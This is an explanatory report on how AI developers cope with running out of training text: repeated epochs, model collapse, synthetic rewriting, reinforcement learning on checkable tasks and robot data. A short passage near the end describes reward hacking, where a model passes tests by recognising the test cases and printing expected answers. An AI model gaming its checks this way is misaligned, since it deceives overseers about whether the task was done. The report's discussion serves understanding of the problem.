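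Even the benefit of four epochs is uncertain at that scale. For a compute-optimal model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion unique tokens, the refitted scaling law predicts that four times as much fresh text would lower loss by 0.0042. Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty for four epochs is 0.0035, which would cancel most of that benefit. Their more flexible penalty, which matched their small runs even better, is 0.46 for the large model with ordinary weight decay. That is more than three times the whole improvement from Chinchilla to a model of this size. With strong weight decay, the penalty is less than 0.0001.

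After four epochs, the 8.7-billion-parameter model of Muennighoff and colleagues had a loss about 0.01 higher than it would have had with fresh text. The simple version predicts a difference of 0.014 and the flexible one 0.038. The simple version looks like the safer guide, but the model tested was more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the example. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, kept improving through 4.25 epochs, but its developers did not train a comparison model on fresh text, so nobody knows how much the repetition hurt its performance.

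## Training on text written by models

Once repeating existing text stops helping, a developer can have a language model write more training text. The usual objection is that this leads to model collapse, in which each generation of models learns the mistakes of the last. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Nature*, made this objection famous.

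### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Collapse can begin with random sampling error alone. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. A statistician draws 100 samples and fits a bell curve to them by calculating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). She then discards the samples, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating the process.

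Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the fitted variance is on average only 99% of the variance of the curve they came from. After t rounds:

expected variance = 0.99^t × original variance

After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of the original variance remains.

That is the average over many repetitions of the experiment, and it is pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happens to grow. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance remains. Statisticians often correct for the bias by dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the average variance constant. But the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

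Rare cases tend to disappear first. In a sample of 100 draws, something with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw has a 37% chance of being absent, and something with a 0.1% chance has a 90% chance of being absent. A bell curve fitted to the sample can still produce extreme values that the sample lacks, but a model that only reproduces items from its training data can't produce a missing one. Language models also introduce errors for two other reasons: no model can represent every pattern in its data, and no training procedure finds the best possible settings.

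Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

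When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text, later generations of the model predicted real articles less well, but their perplexity did not rise indefinitely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that in an earlier version of the Shumailov paper, perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

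The samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with some inaccurate remarks about architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The decline was probably faster because the models produced text using *beam search*. This method looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it discarded unusual wording in every generation.

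### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the main version of this experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that old data usually stays available when new data appears. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote an equally large set of new stories for the next model, which started from scratch.

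The loss rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. The larger training set explains only part of the difference. In a control experiment, the synthetic set grew just as fast but contained none of the earlier data, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Models also deteriorated faster when they wrote more predictable text, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

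Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error exactly for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle column is approximate.

| Round | Each set replaces the last | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Synthetic data joins the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
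| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the last column, the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its random errors move the result 1/i as far and add 1/i² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, even though only 1% of the data is real after 100 rounds.

The experiment with stories was an easy test because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in language for very young children, so there were few rare words or facts to lose. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly when old data stayed in the training set, and the generated faces apparently lost details such as glasses. Keeping the original data prevents a runaway decline, but rare features may still fade.

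### Why researchers still disagree

Later in 2024, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. In their simplest case, a model trained on real and synthetic data has an error that no amount of extra data removes:

remaining error ≈ p² × g

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and g measures how far synthetic examples differ systematically from real ones. They conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. But by their formula, the remaining error at a 1% share is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be with purely synthetic data. At 10% it is one hundredth, and at 35% about one eighth.

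Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the errors in synthetic data are random, so they partly cancel as data accumulates, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the errors are all biased in the same direction, so averaging can't remove them. Chatbots probably make both kinds of error, since they share habits and also make random mistakes.

Other theoretical results also depend on assumptions about the models and data. Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely even when old data is kept. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) discusses how quickly each round's sample must grow to prevent collapse. In the bell-curve case, the error stays bounded if the sample grows faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, but a biased fitting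 method needs even faster growth. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping training stable.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had not happened.

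Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios, mainly because developers keep their old data. Schaeffer also worked on the reply with Gerstgrasser, so this conclusion is not neutral. But Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare cases seriously, and on that point the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

### AI-written pages in web crawls

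Developers who crawl the web now collect synthetic text even if they don't want it. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues used a detection program to check 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl had archived since January 2021. In their sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 35%.

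The second figure is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable publication date, and these pages are not a random sample. A separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35% for newly published websites. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake, so false alarms explain little of the increase.

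If the dated pages were typical, the two figures would imply that only about a quarter of the July sample was newer than ChatGPT. The web is therefore adding synthetic text to human text, as in the more reassuring experiments. By Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, a 10% synthetic share would leave a hundredth of the error left by purely synthetic data. The risk is larger for recent subjects, where models may have written more than a third of the pages.

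In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 9.4% of pages with .com addresses, but on only about 1% of those belonging to American universities and government bodies. People also choose which AI-written pages to publish and often edit them, which may remove some of the errors. But they leave in many of the models' habits, such as the em dash, which is about twice as common on recent pages as it was in 2023.

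A developer can avoid most model-written text by using crawls from before 2023, but those crawls contain nothing about later events. Running a detector over newer crawls would discard only about 1% of human pages if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, but it might miss heavily edited AI text. Neither method provides more human writing, so a developer who needs more text may deliberately produce synthetic text.

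### From textbooks to rewriting

In rewriting, a developer gives a language model a human-written document and an instruction, such as to turn the document into a list of questions and answers. A rambling web page about baking might become six short questions and answers about why dough rises. The model usually writes one version at a time, and the developer can get others by changing the instruction or sampling again. The developer then discards failed attempts, such as texts that break off or ignore the instruction, mixes the remaining rewrites with natural text in a chosen proportion, and trains a new model on the mixture.

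In 2023, Microsoft's Phi project popularized training on text that a model writes without working from a particular source document. Its first model learned to program partly from textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. In 2024, Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method in which a model restates web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's. Nvidia used rewriting to improve poor web pages for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

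These projects left open how good the rewriter has to be. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier evidence in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. In the WRAP experiments, a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion. BeyondWeb, a 2025 study that used trillions of tokens, found little advantage in rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters. It also found that a rewriter's test scores were a poor predictor of the value of its rewrites.

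The choice between rewrites and invented textbooks matters more. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters. The best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text, while rewritten text alone did worse than natural text. Textbook-style text often made models worse even when most of the mixture was natural, especially in smaller training sets. Kang and colleagues also note that one round of training on rewrites mixed with natural text did not cause the damage that some papers on model collapse had led people to expect. They did not test many rounds, so their result does not rule out collapse after repeated training.

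### Putting a price on rewriting

Kang and colleagues treated the synthetic text as free. Roberts and colleagues included its cost in a new scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the familiar penalties for limited model size N and limited training tokens D. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct natural tokens available. E(R), the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, now depends on the mixture:

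E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The five constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. As R rises, the first logarithmic term adds a penalty for having less natural text, while the second reduces the penalty for having few rewrites. The best mixture balances the two. F is a penalty for repetition, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

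P and s are two more fitted constants, and (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text. F is zero unless that number exceeds one.

The computing budget has to pay for both training and rewriting:

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

A rewriter with Nᵣ parameters uses about 2Nᵣ operations to read each token of the source and another 2Nᵣ to write each token of the new version. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, producing a token takes nearly six times as much computation as training a model of 200 million parameters on it, but only 5% as much as training a model of 22 billion. Rewriting therefore takes less computation relative to training as the trained model grows.

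In their first set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of natural text. They used educational web pages archived before 2023, to keep out most AI-written text, and rewrites by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The rewrites were mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They measured loss in bits per byte on 16 kinds of text.

The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to a predicted 32% at 10²². To test the prediction, the researchers trained four models at the larger budget, with 0, 32, 50 and 100% rewrites. The 32% model had the lowest average loss, within 1.1% of the forecast. Because they tested only four shares, the true optimum could be somewhat higher or lower. But the fitted curve also levels off at 32% for this measure, close to the 30% that Kang and colleagues found.

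The winning model had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, although it took about a tenth as much computing to train. The table shows some of the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Text | Natural text only | 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
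| 4chan posts | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

A model trained on rewritten text can evidently outperform the model that did the rewriting, but the rewrites explain only part of its advantage. The new model had 22 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the rewriter, SmolLM2, and the model trained on natural text alone already beat SmolLM2 on six kinds of text. A third of the average improvement from rewrites came from program code. The educational web pages contained little code, while SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of it, so the rewrites passed on knowledge that the web pages lacked. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites eventually rose to 100%.

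The result for general web pages is more useful for judging how much a shortage of text would matter. Replacing about a third of the fresh pages with rewrites made almost no difference to the loss on these pages, so the rewrites were nearly as good for predicting them as new text from the same source.

### A rewriter with nothing extra to teach

A company that builds the most capable model has no better model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation in a second set of experiments. They limited themselves to 5 billion natural tokens and trained target models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each rewriter was the same size as its target and had been trained for one pass over the same 5 billion tokens. To teach it to follow the instructions, they trained it on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These examples came to 7 million tokens, about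 0.14% of the natural text, so they could add little outside knowledge.

The researchers gave each target model enough computing power for 3 to 24 passes over the natural text, and allowed part of it to be used for rewriting instead. Beyond three passes, models trained only on natural text began to overfit. At every model size, the best mixture with rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share for rewrites among those tested rose from 13% with the smallest budget to 71% with the largest.

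When the rewriter is as large as the target, a rewritten token takes 10N operations to produce and train on, compared with 6N for a natural one. At a 71% share, rewrites use 80% of the compute budget. By these figures, the 3-billion-parameter model processed about 81 billion tokens instead of the 120 billion it could have processed by only repeating the original text. About 58 billion of those 81 billion tokens were rewrites, and the model made fewer than five passes over the original text instead of 24, but this smaller, more varied mix worked better than repetition alone.

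Rewrites helped on mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question answering the largest model did better with natural text alone until the budget exceeded six passes. The budgets also exclude the compute used to train the rewriter, which equals one pass over the natural text, or a third of the smallest budget and a twenty-fourth of the largest. Kim and colleagues' ensembles would be a harder baseline for rewrites to beat than the plain repetition used here.

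### Can a model add information it does not have?

Critics of synthetic data argue that a model can't tell another model anything that was not in its own training text. Information theory has an exact version of this argument, the *data-processing inequality*. Let W stand for the facts about the world, T for the human text and S for the text a model writes after learning from T. If S depends on W only through T, then:

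I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

I(W; S) measures how much information S contains about W. However the model rewrites the text, the result cannot contain more information about the world than the original did. This limit applies to the rewriter trained on 5 billion tokens, leaving aside GLM-5.2's few examples, yet its rewrites still improved the target model.

The two results are compatible because the inequality concerns what an ideal reader could work out from the text. A language model, with its limited size and training budget, leaves much of the text's information unused. Similarly, the product of 7,919 and 104,729 adds no information, since the two numbers already determine it, but most people would still find it useful to have the answer written down.

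Rewriting can similarly make the facts in a text easier for a model to learn, though it adds no new facts about the world. A page that says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" trains a model to predict "Australia" from "Canberra". Adding a version that asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra" also trains it to predict "Canberra" from "Australia". With several wordings, memorising one sentence lowers the loss less, so training favours learning the fact itself.

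The critics are right that rewriting has an upper limit. A rewriter cannot report an election held after its text was collected, or explain a craft that nobody has written about. If an instruction calls for details that the source lacks, the rewriter may invent them, and the next model will learn them as facts. New information has to come from outside, for example from a check that keeps only a model's correct answers.

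The computation required would not prevent a developer from using rewriting on a huge scale. Rewriting 400 trillion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 3. How much the developer would gain is uncertain. The test with a limited supply of natural text used one eighty-thousandth of those 400 trillion tokens, and rewrites helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM, another collection of web text. Kazdan and colleagues also found that near-duplicates build up sooner in synthetic text than in natural text.

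Researchers also disagree about whether paraphrases help large models. Qin and colleagues projected in 2026 that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. The results from the 22-billion-parameter model seem to contradict this, but that model had plenty of natural text and a rewriter with more knowledge of code, whereas Qin and colleagues studied paraphrases of a fixed supply of text. A fair test would be to train a model of that size on a limited supply of text and on paraphrases by a rewriter trained only on that same text.

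The rewriting experiments also don't test what happens over many generations of models. The rewriters in the limited-supply test had been trained almost entirely on human text, but a company that rewrites its training set for each new model will soon have rewriters trained largely on rewrites. The experiments on collapse suggest that such a company should keep the human originals in the mixture and rewrite only those originals.

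## Learning from tasks that a computer can check

Rewriting a text can make it easier to learn from, but it adds no facts. A model that attempts problems and has its answers checked does get new information, because the results show which of its methods work. If such practice can produce enough ability, developers could keep improving models without finding more text.

The best-known version of this argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They claim that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that can improve a strong system, and that imitation can't produce theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. They therefore want AI systems to learn mainly from *experience*, the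 data a system generates by acting and observing the results. They argue that a fixed recipe for synthetic data would not be enough, because a system that kept improving would eventually have little left to learn from it.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to measure the results of an AI's actions. If experts grade a health assistant's advice, they can reward only advice that already looks good to them, whereas measuring the user's resting heart rate might show that unpopular advice works. But Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems trained by reinforcement learning mastered only closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that this is why researchers turned to human text.

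### One round of practice

Suppose the task is to calculate 17 × 24. A language model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 408 and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Two attempts are right. The method behind DeepSeek's R1 model then grades each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

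The average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits how much the model can change in one step.

When the model later gets six of the eight right, a right attempt gets only 0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. When it gets all eight right, or all eight wrong, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Unlike a text, which stays useful for several passes however capable the model is, a task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

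In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. At each step the model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts had become much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches, although the program rewarded only the right answer and a required layout.

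### From board games to proofs

DeepMind gave AlphaZero (2017) only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned to play them through *self-play*, playing against itself as AlphaGo Zero had. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead to find better moves than those. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, always against an opponent of its own strength.

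A mathematical problem has no opponent to play against, so researchers needed another source of practice. To build AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric starting conditions. A program that applies the rules of geometry deduced what followed from them, producing 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. A language model trained on these proofs then suggested extra points, such as the midpoint of a side, when the deduction program got stuck.

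AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. Its deduction program alone solved 14. A version trained on 20 million theorems, a fifth of the data, solved 21, and the other 80 million added only four more, so synthetic data can bring diminishing returns even when the supply is unlimited. AlphaGeometry learned by imitating the deduction program's proofs, while DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, learned by trial and error.

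AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean problems, many of them variants. AlphaProof practised proving or disproving these, using computing power equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Silver and Sutton say that people supplied about 100,000 proofs and AlphaProof generated 100 million more.

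At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a later version of AlphaGeometry, it reached a silver-medal score, though it needed days of computing. For the hardest problems, it generated millions of variants of each one and trained on them before trying again.

The systems that handled a wider range of tasks needed more human text. AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry started without any. AlphaProof first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero's practice supplemented this earlier training rather than replacing it. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the attempts would have totaled about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number used in the earlier training.

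The strongest result of 2026 is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics used several independent checkers to certify the proof a day after its release, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. It also reports mathematician James Maynard's comment that no human yet fully understands the proof.

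A checker can evidently assess work beyond its human users, as Silver and Sutton's argument requires. The proof is weaker evidence about training, because neither report explains how Claude acquired the ability. Alpöge also says he directed the project towards a promising approach.

### Companies that do not exist

Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, so AlphaProof's developers only had to supply problems. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, since AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving whatever the translation stated. Office work has no universal checker, so someone has to build a simulated office, set each task and decide how a program will recognise a good result.

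In December 2026, The Atlantic described how companies build training environments for AI agents. According to a summary by the American radio station WOWO, the technology company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with accounts, internal emails, performance reviews and office gossip. Its imaginary employees suffer from burnout and rarely take time off. Another environment contains a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. A builder could plant a contradiction between two of the documents and have a program check whether an AI agent reports it.

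Former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants build these environments. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers tasks that take 50 to 100 *tool calls* (single actions such as searching a database or editing a file). Programs check some of the work. For other tasks, Scale AI supplies *rubrics*, lists of criteria for marking both the result and the steps taken to reach it.

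Investors expect the trade to grow. The startup Plato raised $16 million in October, with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the backers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Sellers rarely publish prices, but The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments within a year.

If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to write and test a task, each task costs $2,000, and a $1 billion budget might buy roughly 500,000 of them. At five cents a word, the same money would buy about 25 billion tokens of new prose, less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training set. A model can also attempt each task many times. But once it has mastered a task, the developer needs a harder one with a check that still works, so the shortage becomes one of tasks and checkers rather than text.

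### New ability or old ability made reliable

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University challenged the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they compared models before and after this training, giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce.

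An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Further training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994, while the further-trained model still never solves B.

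Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a right answer does not prove the reasoning was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning another model judged correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models. This doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues, who also saw those models catch up in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

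Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suggested that most experiments had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. This result is hard to explain if training only selects among solutions the model could already produce, though the evidence comes from a small model and certain kinds of puzzle.

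DeepSeek's own account partly supports Yue and colleagues. In it, Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. The pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had probably been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a broader version of this view. They compare a language model to the oral poets who recombined stock characters and episodes into a new epic at each performance. They argue that AI agents act out the practical knowledge that people have written down. They don't deny that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, so they must think recombination can achieve a lot.

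AlphaZero shows that a system can become skilled through practice even if it starts with almost no ability. But it learned by playing chess against itself, and even when both sides play badly, one of them will sometimes win. A beginner at olympiad mathematics might fail a million times and have no success to learn from. Pretraining gets a language model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and practice can then teach it to solve gradually harder problems.

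The dispute also matters less to users than to theorists. A model that finds the right answer once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Learning to give that answer reliably makes the model more useful, even if it could already find the answer occasionally.

### One mark for a long attempt

Training on checkable tasks may still be too inefficient to replace much of the training on text. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but an attempt at a task may run to 10,000 tokens and be marked only right or wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the sparser feedback reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor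 of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its mark carries this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table shows the result for several success rates. The middle column gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures, which DeepSeek's method requires to learn anything from the group.

| Success rate | Chance of a useful group of 16 | Information per attempt |
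|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 99% | 0.81 bits |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |

Models are nearer the bottom of the table on long tasks, because an agent that is 95% reliable on each tool call gets through 100 calls without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. Long tasks also take longer to check. Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on software engineering for this reason, and R1 was only slightly better at it than the previous model.

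A simple comparison with text exaggerates the gap, though. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, a token carries about 2.8 bits of surprise, but by the refitted scaling law most of this is unpredictable whatever the model learns. Only about 0.16 of the loss, or 0.23 bits per token, is left to learn. A text of 10,000 tokens would then offer about 2,300 bits rather than 28,000, while marking an attempt of the same length gives one bit at most.

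A model can also learn a lot from very little information. R1-Zero's 5.3 million marks for right and wrong answers contained at most about 0.7 megabytes of information, less than many photographs. That seems too little to teach the model much new mathematics, which favours Yue and colleagues' view that it already had the knowledge. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaZero still found better strategies than people had in centuries. Those strategies follow from the rules, and AlphaZero used computing to work them out through practice.

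The amount of information a model receives therefore limits its learning of facts more than its learning of skills. A model can develop a better method of proof through practice, but it can't learn the boiling point of a new solvent unless its environment provides that information.

### Work without an answer key

Most jobs include work that no program can mark reliably, such as advising a client or deciding which experiment is worth doing. Developers hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to this work. DeepSeek's tests of R1 after each stage of training give some evidence. They included AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which another language model judges replies to general requests.

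| Test | Before practice on checkable tasks | After it | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on checkable tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points but had little consistent effect on the general test scores. Those scores rose sharply only in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards from models trained to predict which reply is more helpful. That rise may overstate R1's improvement, because a language model supplied the preferences behind those rewards and a language model also graded the tests.

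OpenAI reported a more encouraging result at the 2025 olympiad, where its gold-medal answers were proofs in ordinary language, several pages long, that Lean can't check. The company credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a method built for mathematics. But experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid. Research evaluations have no such standard, and METR found the AI-designed ones useless. Skill seems to carry over more easily to similar tasks than to tasks that depend on judgement.

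Rubrics may make a judgement easier to check by dividing it into smaller questions. A program can't determine whether a legal memo gives good advice, but a model can check whether it cites the right statute and mentions the deadline and the missing document. However, a memo can meet every item on the rubric and still give bad advice.

With any kind of checker, a model can learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, it can write a program that passes its tests by recognising the test cases and printing the expected answers. Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking. Their rule-based checks for mathematics were harder to cheat, but they could not build equally dependable checks for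 writing.

Silver and Sutton propose rewarding real consequences, such as profit or exam results, and letting users correct the choice of reward when it goes wrong. Profit is harder to fake than a good impression on a grader, but it depends partly on luck and takes time to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials, which nobody can complete overnight. If each result took a month, 1,000 agents working at once would need about 440 years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero did.

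## Training data from simulators of the physical world

Trials in the real world are slow, but a computer can sometimes simulate their results. Robotics depends on simulation because it is already short of data. Hardly anyone has had a reason to publish the exact movements of a robot folding towels, so the web doesn't supply robot data the way it supplies text.

### How little robot data exists

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg describes the shortage of robot data as a 100,000-year gap. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), a Science Robotics editorial, he estimates that a person would need about that long to take in the text and images used to train a large model. The figure is plausible, since reading Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens without a break, at 250 words a minute, would take about 91,000 years.

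Robot training data has to pair video with the commands that moved the motors. Developers mostly collect it by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the video and commands. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. He said that at that rate, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot.

Many people can record at once, though. *DemoFoundry* (2026), a study of computer-generated robot data, uses a cost of $290 per usable hour of teleoperation. At that rate, a hundred thousand years of recordings, or 876 million hours, would cost about $254 billion, roughly a third of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend this year. Getting varied recordings would be harder than paying for the hours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that robot recordings are so similar that much of a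 dataset behaves like repeated data.

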